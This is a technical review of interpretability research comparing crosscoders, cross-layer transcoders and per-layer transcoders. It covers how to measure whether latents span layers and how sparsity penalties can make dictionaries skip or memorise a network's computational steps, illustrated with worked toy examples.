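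Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the network does not carry these features through the residual stream unchanged. That is probably right for many latents, but drift in the decoder vectors is imperfect evidence for it, because if a later layer adds a related feature on the same tokens, the decoder vector turns towards it even though the original feature is unchanged.

A different experiment suggests that sharing is strongest between layers at similar depths. The researchers trained an acausal crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of different sizes, and recorded each latent's decoder norm at all 30 layers. They then summarized the norms as mixtures of four patterns, a number they chose. One pattern covered the early layers of all three models and another the later layers. The other two covered middle layers, one for the smallest model and one for the two larger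 ones. The researchers describe this analysis as very preliminary.

To study a single MLP, they trained a crosscoder that reads the residual stream before the MLP and reconstructs both that stream and the MLP's output. Comparing each latent's decoder norms in the two places revealed three clear groups. Some latents had decoder weight only in the stream before the MLP, so the MLP did nothing with them that the dictionary could detect. Others had weight only in the output, so they may be features the MLP newly computed. The third group had weight in both.

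Latents with weight in both the MLP's input and its output matter for duplication, because the MLP is writing something about a feature already readable in its input. The researchers took latents with between 30% and 70% of their norm in the output and checked whether the input and output decoder vectors pointed the same way. On average the two vectors aligned only weakly, and alignment varied widely across latents. An MLP that only amplified a feature would write along that feature's existing direction, so amplification accounts for only part of this group.

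The lower loss shows only that activity at different layers is linearly correlated, not that several layers compute a feature together. A crosscoder learns from recorded activations, so it would learn the same latents from two networks with the same activations, even if later layers amplify a feature in one and compute a share of it from the original evidence in the other. Lindsey and colleagues say that settling which is happening would take more research, ideally an analysis of the circuits themselves.

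### Cross-layer against per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs with PLTs on an 18-layer model, using up to 10 million latents in total for each method. The largest CLT had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5% and averaged 88 active latents per token. The CLTs did better than the PLTs on reconstruction, sparsity and two automated measures of how interpretable the latents are. Switching from PLTs to CLTs also improved attribution graph scores more than any other change of method.

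Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on reconstruction errors. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from latents or tokens instead of errors, averaged with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens instead of errors.

| 10 million latents | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
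| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Two graphs can be almost equally complete and still differ this much in replacement score. Suppose every node in a chain gets 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from errors. Completeness is 0.8 however long the chain is. The replacement score is 0.8 after one step, 0.64 after two and 0.41 after four, because errors account for 20% of the remaining influence at each step.

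Ameisen and colleagues report average path lengths of 2.3 steps for the CLT and 3.7 for the PLTs. Putting these into the chain gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 for the CLT and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 for the PLTs, both close to the reported scores. The match may be partly luck, since the researchers list the path lengths and the scores beside graphs for different prompts. Still, it suggests that the CLT explains each step only slightly better than the PLTs and gets most of its advantage from having fewer steps. A dictionary that left out a step the network really performs would score higher for the same reason.

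A CLT takes more compute to train than PLTs with the same number of latents. The model has 17 layers with MLPs, so PLTs need 17 decoder matrices and a CLT needs 153, one for each pair of a reading layer and a writing layer. Ameisen and colleagues report that, for the same training compute, CLTs were better than PLTs on some measures and comparable on others. They also suggest that a single linear map between each pair of layers, shared by all latents, might capture most of the benefit. This would work only if the directions of different features change in similar ways across layers.

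### Does the saving hold in other models?

Open replications support the claim that CLTs give smaller graphs, but few of them include a per-layer baseline. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They generally found that CLT graphs needed fewer nodes and edges than single-layer transcoder graphs. They plot the comparison for one prompt on the 1-billion-parameter model, where any given number of CLT latents accounted for more of the influence on the output than the same number of single-layer transcoder latents.

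Both kinds of dictionary improved when the researchers added an affine skip connection, a linear map from an MLP's input straight to its output. If an MLP only passes features on along new directions, this map can do the same without using latents for them. It may therefore be possible to remove some of the redundancy between layers one layer at a time. The CLT still performed better when both dictionaries had skip connections.

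McDougall and colleagues also found copies when they tried to save training time by joining single-layer dictionaries into multi-layer ones. Latents from different layers often represented more or less the same concept. The researchers then went through the layers in order, and each time they chose a latent, they excluded the most similar latents in later layers. After further training, the decoder vectors of a crosscoder built this way remained fairly similar to their starting values. This suggests that single-layer latents approximate shared ones well, although training may also have stayed near its starting point.

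The number of parameters in a multi-layer dictionary grows with the square of the number of layers, which limits how far anyone has tested this. McDougall and colleagues trained CLTs only for the two smallest of the five Gemma models they studied. They trained weakly causal crosscoders for all five, but on just four layers in each, between 25% and 85% of the way through the network.

Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, trained a CLT with 65,536 latents per layer on Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model from Meta. The model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so the CLT's 136 decoder matrices hold about 18 billion weights, while the model itself has little more than 1 billion parameters. Training took 17 hours on eight GPUs. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for this model and GPT-2. They trained no PLTs for comparison, so the scores show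 that others can train good CLTs but give little evidence of how much a CLT saves.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence from Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model from Alibaba. Its CLT activates exactly 360 latents per token, chosen from all layers together. The middle layers, which are hardest to reconstruct, had the most active latents, with a peak of 14.4 per token on average at layer 16, while the last layer had 0.9. Latents from earlier layers reconstruct part of the last layers' output, so the last layers need few latents of their own.

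The selection rule may encourage this, however, because it ranks latents by activation times the combined length of their decoder vectors, and an early latent has more layers to write to. The flexible budget reduced the unexplained variance only to 27.1%, from 27.6% for a CLT with a fixed ten latents per layer. The training recipe mattered more. A CLT with the JumpReLU activation left 32.2% unexplained with 452 active latents. The result of a comparison between CLTs and PLTs could therefore depend on how well each was trained.

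The clearest case without a saving comes from images. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its image network cuts a picture into patches, treats each patch as a token, and adds a classification token whose final vector represents the whole picture. They replaced all 12 MLPs with either CLTs or PLTs, each keeping 128 latents per token at every layer, and measured how often the model still classified images correctly:

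| Test set | Original | PLTs, all tokens | CLT, all tokens | PLTs, classification token | CLT, classification token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65% | 53.89% | 51.12% | 61.40% | 61.74% |
| COCO | 43.12% | 39.54% | 39.12% | 43.22% | 43.36% |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42% | 70.10% | 68.90% | 80.46% | 80.86% |

The PLTs were slightly better on every test set when all tokens were replaced. The CLT was ahead by less than half a point when only the classification token was replaced, and by between 0.1 and 1 point when the researchers replaced only the last five MLPs for all tokens.

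The CLT's weights suggest why. For patch tokens, most of the reconstruction at each layer came from latents that read at that same layer, so there was little to share across layers. For the classification token, many earlier layers contributed. Chatzoudis and colleagues compared accuracy after replacement but not graphs, so a CLT could still give shorter graphs in this model.

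## Do the latents of a shared dictionary really belong to many layers?

Lindsey and colleagues took a large decoder norm at many layers as a sign that a crosscoder latent's feature spans those layers. Barez and colleagues similarly say that crosscoders reveal which features persist unchanged and which later layers modify.

The sparsity penalty gives some reason to trust decoder norms, since a long decoder vector increases the loss at a layer where it doesn't reduce the error. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues used the same kind of penalty to train crosscoders on two models instead of several layers. They counted a latent as shared if its norms in the two models were similar, and as exclusive if nearly all of its norm was in one model.

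Their results also show how norms can overstate sharing. A shared latent incurs the penalty twice but reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is twice that of an exclusive latent. If a dictionary has too few latents to represent every feature, training favours the shared ones. In tests on artificial data with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents fired more often than the shared ones, which suggests that each had to cover more to be worth learning. With 450 features and 4,096 latents, the difference disappeared.

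The same arithmetic should apply to layers, since a latent that helps at eight layers brings eight times the benefit of one that helps at a single layer. A small crosscoder would then hold too many features that span many layers, and a random sample of its latents would make such features look more common than they are.

A more basic limitation is that decoder norms describe only what a latent writes. The encoder determines when the latent activates, and it may read almost entirely from one layer even if the decoder norms are the same at every layer. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues measured both the encoder and the decoder and concluded that crosscoder latents are much more local than their decoder norms suggest.

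### Two ways to count a latent's layers

Norm coherence is the sum of a latent's decoder norms divided by the largest of them:

cⁿᵢ = Σₗ ‖dᵢ(l)‖ / maxₗ ‖dᵢ(l)‖

This number is 1 if the latent writes to only one of the crosscoder's L layers, and L if its norm is the same at all of them.

Functional coherence is the same kind of ratio, but it uses the effect of each layer on the latent's activation. To measure that effect, Demou and colleagues replace one layer's vector with zeros in the crosscoder's input and compute the activation again. The network itself does not change. If fᵢ(x) is the normal activation and fᵢ(x₋ₗ) is the activation without layer l, the two steps are

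Sᵢ(l) = average over tokens of |fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x₋ₗ)| / (fᵢ(x) + ε)

cᶠᵢ = Σₗ Sᵢ(l) / maxₗ Sᵢ(l)

The constant ε is 10⁻⁸ and prevents division by zero. Here is an example for one token and a crosscoder that covers four layers, where the four contributions add up to an activation of 10:

| Layer | Decoder norm | Contribution to the activation | Activation without this layer | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
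| 9 | 0.9 | 8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 11 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.05 |

The norm coherence is 3.6/1.0 = 3.6, close to the maximum of 4. The functional coherence is 1.0/0.8 = 1.25. This latent writes to four layers but gets nearly all its evidence from layer 9.

Functional coherence also depends on how close a latent is to switching off. Suppose the latent in the table has an offset of −9, so its activation is 1 instead of 10. Removing either layer 9 or layer 10 reduces the activation to zero, and removing either layer 11 or layer 12 reduces it to 0.5. The relative changes are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the functional coherence is 3, although the encoder weights are unchanged.

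Tokens on which the latent is off cause a different problem. If removing a layer turns the latent on at strength 1 for one of these tokens, the change divided by ε is 100 million. Demou and colleagues averaged over ten million tokens, so one such token would add 10 to a layer's score, while ordinary changes are mostly between 0 and 1. Their definition does not limit the average to tokens on which the latent fires. Their code may do so, but if it doesn't, a few such tokens could determine the score, and a latent that one layer normally suppresses would have a functional coherence close to 1.

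### Wide decoders and narrow encoders

Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. Each crosscoder had 16,384 latents, with an average of 64 active per token. It covered the residual stream after eight consecutive layers in the middle of the model, such as layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M's 24, so both coherence scores could range from 1 to 8.

On Pythia-410M, average norm coherence was above 7 and average functional coherence was about 2. Most latents wrote to all eight layers almost equally, but their activations depended mainly on one or two layers.

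The setup probably contributed to the high norm coherence. These crosscoders have no penalty on decoder norms, so training puts less pressure on decoder vectors to shrink when they contribute little to reconstruction. The eight layers are also adjacent and in the middle of the network, where the residual stream changes slowly, whereas Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder covered a whole model.

Demou and colleagues regard the gap between the two scores as a failure of the crosscoder. They compared the latents with the highest and lowest functional coherence in one of their modified crosscoders, trained on Gemma 2 2B. The highest-scoring latents responded to concepts, such as verbs of advocacy ("lobbying", "campaigned", "pleaded"), which scored 7.1, and US states and cities, which scored 6.9. The lowest-scoring latents scored 1.0 and responded to digits, closing brackets and fragments of words.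 Norm coherence hardly separated the two groups, since it was between 5.5 and 7.4 for all these examples.

### Shared factors and missing layers

Demou and colleagues propose two causes. First, an ordinary crosscoder has separate encoder and decoder weights for each layer, and nothing in the design connects a latent's weights at layer 9 with its weights at layer 10. Second, the training loss does not penalize a latent for relying on a single layer. Their factorized masked crosscoder (fmxcoder) changes both.

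To connect the layers, they replace the weights with a low-rank factorization called a tensor ring. The encoder has one weight for each combination of stream coordinate j, latent i and layer l, and the factorization computes that weight from three small matrices:

weight(j, i, l) = trace(Aⱼ Bᵢ Cₗ)

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. Each coordinate has its own matrix A, each latent its own B and each layer its own C. All latents share the same eight layer matrices, so changing one of these matrices during training affects every latent's weights at that layer. The decoder has a factorization of the same form.

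This couples the latents but barely limits them. In the version for Pythia-410M, B is a 302 × 27 matrix, so each latent has 8,154 encoder parameters of its own. A latent in the ordinary crosscoder has 8,192, one for each of the 1,024 stream coordinates at each of eight layers. Demou and colleagues chose these sizes to match the ordinary crosscoder's parameter count, so much of any improvement may come from the weights being easier to train.

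The second change, stochastic layer masking, gives each layer a 5% chance of reaching the encoder as zeros for every token during training, but the crosscoder must still reconstruct all eight layers. About a third of tokens lose at least one layer (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34). A latent that reads only one layer does not activate when that layer is masked, which worsens the reconstruction of all eight layers.

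On Pythia-410M, functional coherence stayed at about 2 with the factorization alone or with masking applied to an ordinary crosscoder. Combining the two changes roughly doubled it. Demou and colleagues explain that masking can only adjust the weights at layers a latent already uses, while the shared factors let the latent extend to new layers.

The evidence that independent weights cause the low scores is weaker. Demou and colleagues also trained factorized crosscoders with an eighth of the parameters, which constrains each latent heavily by leaving it only 963 encoder parameters. Yet without masking, functional coherence stayed between 1.5 and 2.1 at every size. Raising the masking probability to 10% increased it to about 4.1 at full size.

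Without masking, the modified crosscoders halved the ordinary crosscoder's reconstruction error on GPT-2 small and cut it by about 38% on Gemma 2 2B. Masking raised the error only slightly. On Gemma, though, a separate SAE for each layer still had a lower error than any of the crosscoders.

Demou and colleagues also tested whether single latents match known categories. For each of six classification tasks, such as the topic of a news story or the programming language of a file, they picked the one latent that best separated the classes. The average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were:

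| Model | SAE | Ordinary crosscoder | Factorized | Factorized and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The results are evidence against the idea that ordinary crosscoders do badly because of low functional coherence. On Pythia-410M, the factorization raised the F1 score by 27 points while functional coherence stayed at about 2. Masking then doubled the coherence but lowered the score by six points. The version without masking produced the best classifiers on all four models.

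They also asked GPT-4o-mini to judge, from the tokens that activated each latent most strongly, whether the latent responded to meaning or to a surface pattern such as punctuation. On GPT-2 small, it judged 160 latents semantic in the ordinary crosscoder and 2,045 in the masked and factorized one. The number also rose from 128 to 1,324 on Pythia-410M, from 399 to 1,195 on Pythia-1.4B and from 405 to 3,319 on Gemma 2 2B.

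These differences are large, but the comparison left out the factorized crosscoder without masking, so we can't tell which change produced them. Part of the rise in semantic latents also comes from the judge classifying more latents overall. On Pythia-410M, it sorted only 3,312 of the ordinary crosscoder's 16,384 latents into either group, against 10,398 in the modified version. The semantic share of the classified latents rose from about 4% to 13%, a smaller gain than the tenfold rise in the count. Demou and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is not always reliable on this distinction. All their main results also come from a single training run for each model and version, so they did not measure how much the scores vary by chance.

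### Does a low score describe the network or the encoder?

Suppose layer 8 writes a feature at strength 1 and nothing changes it up to layer 15. An encoder can read the feature from layer 8 alone with a weight of 1, or from all eight layers with a weight of ⅛ each. Both encoders give the same activation on every token and, with the same decoder, the same loss. The functional coherence is 1 for the first encoder and 8 for the second, although the network is identical. In this case the norm coherence of 8 describes the network better, because the feature is present at all eight layers.

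The digit detectors fit this account. Whether a token is a digit is clear from the token itself, and that information is probably easy to read at any of the eight layers. The encoder needs to read only one of them, so a score of 1.0 doesn't show that the latent describes the stream poorly.

However, if every copy of a feature were equally good, training would not usually produce a latent that reads only one or two layers. With identical copies, training would change the encoder weights at all eight layers by the same amount, so a latent that started with small weights would end up reading all the layers about equally. The growth of the residual stream with depth would make little difference. If the feature grew by 4.5% per layer, as the stream of GPT-2 XL does, and the encoder weights grew in proportion, the functional coherence would still be about 6.

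The low scores therefore suggest that the copies are not interchangeable for the encoder. The feature's direction may change from layer to layer, making it easier to read cleanly at one layer than at the others. A feature may also first appear partway through the eight layers. An encoder could then give layer 10 a positive weight and layer 9 a negative one, which cancels interference present at both layers and leaves what layer 10 added. Such a latent would depend heavily on two layers. The scores could also be low partly because of how the formula treats tokens on which a latent is off.

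Functional coherence is even less informative about cross-layer superposition, at least on the residual stream. In the small network that computes |x|, one layer writes ReLU(x) and the next writes ReLU(−x). After both layers, the stream contains all of |x|, so an encoder that reads only the later layer recovers the full feature and scores 1. A crosscoder trained on the two MLP outputs would have to read both, because neither contains |x| on its own. If positive and negative inputs were equally common, its latent for |x| would score 2. Demou and colleagues list training crosscoders on MLP outputs among the tests still to be done.

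Masking creates the opposite problem, because it rewards an encoder for reading from many layers even when the feature only persists from one layer to the next. In the example with eight identical copies, a latent that reads one layer loses its whole activation on 5% of tokens, for an average squared error of 0.05. A latent that reads an eighth of its activation from each layer loses only an eighth for each masked layer, and its average squared error is about 0.008. Training therefore favours the second latent, although both describe the same network.

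A high score after masking means that the information was available at several layers. Persistence, amplification or joint computation would each be enough to make it available. Masking did not raise the scores of the ordinary crosscoder, so it does not always force latents to spread, but a masked crosscoder's scores partly result from its training.

### Latents that copy single neurons

Functional coherence can't distinguish between the latents of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), because each latent reads one layer by design and so scores 1. It is still uncertain whether the layers a latent writes to belong with the layer it reads.

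*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) addresses this question by comparing latents with the network's own neurons. The models studied have gated MLPs, in which a neuron's output is the product of two terms, each computed from its own weighted sum of the residual stream. When the output is large, the neuron responds mainly to one input direction if the output is positive and to another if it is negative. A latent counts as a neuron feature if its encoder points along one of these input directions and its decoder points along the same neuron's output direction, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 for both.

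Most of Shabalin and Piotrowski's evidence concerns per-layer transcoders. In 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features made up about half of all active latents in late layers, although they were a small part of each dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in their input. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two responses was about 0.3. It was also about 0.3 with the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 with the remaining latents. When they retrained a transcoder from a different random seed, most of the latents that reappeared were neuron features.

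They then examined two open CLTs, one with 32,768 latents per layer for the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B and one with 16,384 per layer for the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B. For a latent that reads at layer k, they calculated the share of its squared decoder norm that goes to later layers:

cross-layer decoder ratio = Σₗ₍ₗ﹥ₖ₎ ‖dᵢ(k→l)‖² / Σₗ₍ₗ≥ₖ₎ ‖dᵢ(k→l)‖²

A latent with norm 1 at its own layer and ½ at each of four later layers has a ratio of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If all five norms were equal, the ratio would be 0.8.

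Latents whose encoders matched a neuron more closely wrote less to later layers, with a negative correlation at every layer, from −0.59 to −0.93. Latents that matched no neuron generally had ratios above 0.8. The late layers also contained a distinct group of neuron-aligned latents with ratios of about 0.5.

A latent can have a ratio above 0.8 even if its norms are equal at every layer it writes to. At layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, a latent can write to its own layer and seven later ones, so equal norms would give 0.875. At layer 0, they would give 0.96. The ratio also isn't adjusted for the size of each layer's MLP output, so if later MLPs write longer vectors, a latent that explains the same fraction of every output will have a higher ratio.

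Even the neuron-aligned latents are spread across more layers than the neurons they match. A neuron writes to the residual stream only at its own layer, so an exact copy would have a ratio of zero. With a ratio of 0.5, half of the latent's squared norm goes towards predicting what later MLPs write when that neuron fires, whether they amplify its output or transform it.

Shabalin and Piotrowski take the negative correlation, together with their results on per-layer transcoders, as a sign that the cross-layer connections do not follow the network's own computation. But cross-layer superposition would produce the same correlation. If neurons in several layers computed a feature together, its latent would match none of them closely and would have to write to all their layers, while a latent that copied one neuron would match it closely and need to write only to that neuron's layer.

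The ratio alone is not enough to choose between these readings, because it describes the dictionary's weights, as decoder norms do for a crosscoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski call this part of their work preliminary. They did not run the response comparison on the two CLTs, and they draw no conclusion about whether the CLT latents that match no neuron are faithful to the model.

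## Why might a shared dictionary skip steps that the network performs?

A latent in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can write to every later layer. Training can therefore use an early latent to predict the output of a later MLP, even if that MLP computed its output from an intermediate result. The reconstruction loss measures only how accurate the dictionary's output is, and the usual sparsity penalty can be lower for this shortcut than for the real steps.

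It is hard to tell whether a CLT skips steps in a language model, because nobody knows the model's true steps. Lange and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* by building a tiny network whose steps they chose.

### Two XORs and an AND

The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. The expression is true when a differs from b and c differs from d, which happens for 4 of the 16 possible input combinations.

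The network has two MLP layers, a residual stream and no attention. Lange and colleagues set all the weights by hand. Layer 0 has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Layer 1 has a single neuron, which reads their outputs:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

Each of these nine values has its own direction in the stream, so they don't interfere with one another.

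For the input a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1, neurons e and h each compute ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, and the other two compute ReLU(−3) = 0. Layer 1 adds the four outputs to get 2, subtracts 1 and outputs i = 1, which is correct because both XORs are true. If we change d to −1, then c and d are equal, so g and h are both 0. The sum is then 1, and i is 0.

This is a multi-step circuit. The layer 1 neuron reads only layer 0's output. Without that output, it would compute ReLU(−1) = 0 for every input.

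### Eight latents and no second step

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on the MLP inputs and outputs for all 16 inputs, with 32 JumpReLU latents per layer. They standardized the activations so that errors in the two layers counted equally. The layer 0 latents read a, b, c and d, and each has one decoder vector for layer 0 and another for layer 1. The layer 1 latents write only to layer 1's output. They read the stream after layer 0, which also contains e, f, g and h.

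With enough sparsity pressure, the CLT reconstructed both layers perfectly without ever activating a layer 1 latent. It used only eight layer 0 latents, with about two active per input. Four correspond to the inputs for which the expression is true, and they directly set the intermediate values and the final output, i. Each of the other four detects that one of the XORs is false and cancels the matching intermediate values. It also writes negatively to i, which cancels what the first four contribute on false inputs.

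On the input traced above, the only active latent detects the combination and writes the values of e, h and i at once. An attribution graph would show arrows from a, b, c and d to this latent and from the latent to the output. Layer 1 never reads those four inputs, but the graph would make it look as though both MLPs computed their outputs from them in parallel, as in cross-layer superposition.

The researchers also trained per-layer transcoders (PLTs), which reconstructed the network just as well. The layer 1 transcoder kept the intermediate step, since it had nonzero encoder weights only for e, f, g and h, and its latents activated only on the four true inputs.

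Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that a CLT with zero error on its training data could still have learned a different function from the network's. They hoped to reduce this risk by training on broad data and by making the CLT match the activations at every layer instead of only the final output. In the XOR network, the CLT left out the second step even though the training data included every possible input and the CLT matched both layers exactly.

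### What the penalty counts

The sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use for CLTs adds up one term for each latent:

λ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the latent's activation, and dᵢ is the vector made by joining its decoder vectors for all the layers it writes to. The function tanh(z) is close to z when z is small and levels off at 1 when z is large. The constant c sets how soon it levels off. For a strongly active latent the term is close to λ, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active latents.

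Latents that are not active cost nothing, however many there are. This makes lookup tables attractive, because a table can have a great many entries and use only one at a time. In the XOR network, we can compare the trained CLT with two dictionaries made by hand. One copies the network and has a latent for each of the five neurons. The other has a latent for each of the 12 inputs on which any neuron fires, and that latent writes all the correct values for both layers. The number of active latents depends on the input:

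| Inputs | Copy of the network | Trained CLT | One latent per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both XORs true (4 inputs) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| One XOR true (8 inputs) | 1 | 2 or 3 | 1 |
| Neither XOR true (4 inputs) | 0 | 2 or 3 | 0 |
| Average | 1.25 | about 2 | 0.75 |

The full lookup table is the sparsest of the three, so a penalty on active latents favours a dictionary that ignores the network's steps. But the trained CLT used more latents than the faithful copy would have, so the penalty alone doesn't explain why training arrived at this solution. Standardization may be part of the reason. It subtracts the mean from each output, so a neuron that is off has a negative target instead of zero, and the CLT may have needed extra latents to reproduce that target on the false inputs.

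Lookup tables become impractical as the number of combinations grows. If the network took the AND of ten XORs, 1,024 different inputs would make the expression true, and a table would need a latent for each. A copy of the network would need 21 latents. With 20 XORs, the table would need about a million latents just for the true cases, while the copy would need 41. Lange and colleagues accept that such shortcuts may be infeasible for larger problems, and that a CLT might then have to represent the intermediate steps.

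### Ten layers for the price of one

The penalty is also relatively small for latents that write to many layers, because it uses the length of a latent's decoder vectors joined into one, rather than the sum of their separate lengths. For N decoder vectors of length 1, the joined length is √N and the sum is N. With ten layers, these are about 3.16 and 10.

Now suppose that ten MLPs in a row each write a vector of length 1 whenever some early property is present. We can reconstruct their outputs with ten latents, one at each layer, or with one early latent that writes to all ten. If every activation is 1 and λ is 1, the penalties are:

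| Penalty | Ten separate latents | One latent, joined length | One latent, summed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tanh | 10 | 3.16 | 10 |
| tanh with c = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| tanh with c = 1 | 7.62 | 0.996 | 1.000 |

With the joined length and c = 1, the ten separate latents incur almost eight times the penalty of the single latent. A latent that writes to one layer has a penalty of 0.76. Writing to nine more layers adds only 0.23, while activating a new latent at just one of those layers would add another 0.76. Lange and colleagues describe the additional decoder vectors as almost free.

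This reduction in the penalty is useful if the ten MLPs amplify one feature or compute it jointly, because a CLT is meant to merge such copies. But the penalty depends only on the activations and the lengths of the decoder vectors, so the reduction is the same if the ten MLPs carry out ten different steps, each depending on the one before. Training therefore favors skipping steps as much as merging copies whenever an early latent can predict the later outputs well enough.

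Whether an early latent can do so depends on the computation. Lange and colleagues point to the universal approximation theorem, which implies that a wide enough shallow network can approximate a deep one. A CLT resembles a very wide shallow network because an early latent can reach any later layer after a single nonlinear step. The theorem doesn't limit how wide the network has to be, and the XOR example shows how quickly the width can grow.

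The original crosscoder loss avoids the discount because Lindsey and colleagues sum the decoder lengths and use no tanh, so ten latents and one latent both get a penalty of 10. According to a later note on comparing models, in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, summing the lengths encourages latents that belong to only one model. It should likewise encourage latents that belong to only one layer. According to the same note, a crosscoder could instead use a tanh penalty or TopK, which perform better. But a tanh can bring the discount back even when the lengths are summed, as the last row of the table shows.

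### Is the one-step account wrong if its predictions are perfect?

A reader could object that the two descriptions of the XOR network are equally good, since the network is small and one layer of four neurons can compute the answer exactly. The neuron for the traced input is ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3), which is 1 on that input and 0 on the other fifteen. The other three inputs whose answer is true have similar neurons.

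In an online discussion of the work, one reader suggested testing the CLT on inputs other than +1 and −1 and checking whether the PLTs did better. If the CLT had learned a different mechanism from the network's, their outputs should differ on inputs the CLT hadn't seen. Lange found the idea interesting and said it might also work in real language models.

The test would not distinguish the four-neuron version from the original network if the inputs stayed between −1 and +1, because both compute ReLU(|a − b| + |c − d| − 3) on that range. For example, with a = 0.9, b = −0.9, c = −0.8 and d = 0.9, both give 0.5. They can differ only outside that range. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, neuron e outputs 2, so the original network gives i = 1 even though c and d are equal, while the four-neuron version gives 0.

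The trained CLT would probably fail sooner, because it learned from only 16 points and its JumpReLU latents switch on abruptly at a threshold, where the original network's output changes smoothly. But the calculation shows that two mechanisms can agree over a wide range of inputs that neither was fitted to.

Lange makes a similar point with multiplication. One model could multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school. Both would give the right answer for every pair of numbers, including new ones, but they would work differently inside. He concludes that faithfulness requires more than correct behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The reader was content to leave the definition of faithfulness open, but said he cared about an unfaithful circuit only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

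Another reader asked whether the circuit matters if a one-layer account reconstructs everything. Lange replied that the purpose of a CLT is to show how the model solved the task, and that a one-layer CLT cannot be faithful here because the real circuit has two separate steps.

Both readers have a point if the goal is only to predict the network's output, but the one-step account goes wrong when someone changes the network's internal state. If we delete e, f, g and h from the stream after layer 0, the real network outputs i = 0 on every input. The CLT still predicts 1 on the traced input, because its latent has already set its contribution to layer 1. Researchers who use attribution graphs to decide where to intervene, or to check whether a model calculates an intermediate result, need an account that correctly predicts the effects of such changes.

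### Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too

PLTs can also learn the wrong mechanism, so the fact that they recovered the XOR circuit does not make them a reliable reference for judging a CLT. Olah (2025) shows this for a single layer in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a note he labels very preliminary.

Olah distinguishes between modelling a representation and modelling a computation. An SAE describes what a layer's activations contain. If its latents are interpretable and explain the activations, a researcher won't be misled about those contents, though the computation may be hard to understand in terms of the latents. A transcoder replaces the computation, so it can have interpretable latents and a low error while working differently from the network.

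His example is a layer that outputs the absolute value of each coordinate of its input. For coordinate i, the output is yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ), so two neurons per coordinate compute it exactly. In the training data, each coordinate is usually zero and occasionally a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this layer with a tanh penalty learns almost exactly these neurons.

Olah then mixed in one repeated input, p, which has 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 everywhere else. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional latent that responds to p and writes p:

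y = p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Here λ is a scale inside the latent, not the sparsity coefficient, and b is an offset. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. The layer itself treats p like any other input, so the transcoder has memorized something the layer has not. The transcoder's latents for the three individual coordinates also changed direction so that they stay off when the input is p.

Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2. On p, the sum p·x is 3 and the latent's activation is 1, so it writes 1 to each of the three coordinates, which matches the real layer. If the first coordinate rises to 1.1, the real layer outputs 1.1, 1 and 1, but the transcoder's latent has activation 1.1 and writes 1.1 to all three coordinates.

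The cause is the same reduction in the sparsity penalty as before, but across several coordinates instead of several layers. Without the tanh, the faithful solution has a penalty of 3 because it uses three active latents on p, while the datapoint feature has a penalty of √3, or about 1.73. Once the tanh levels off, the ratio of the penalties is about 3 to 1. Olah found that datapoint features require both a repeated input and pressure towards sparsity, and that their strength depends on the product of the two. Repeated text is common in language model training data, so a transcoder for a real model could meet both conditions.

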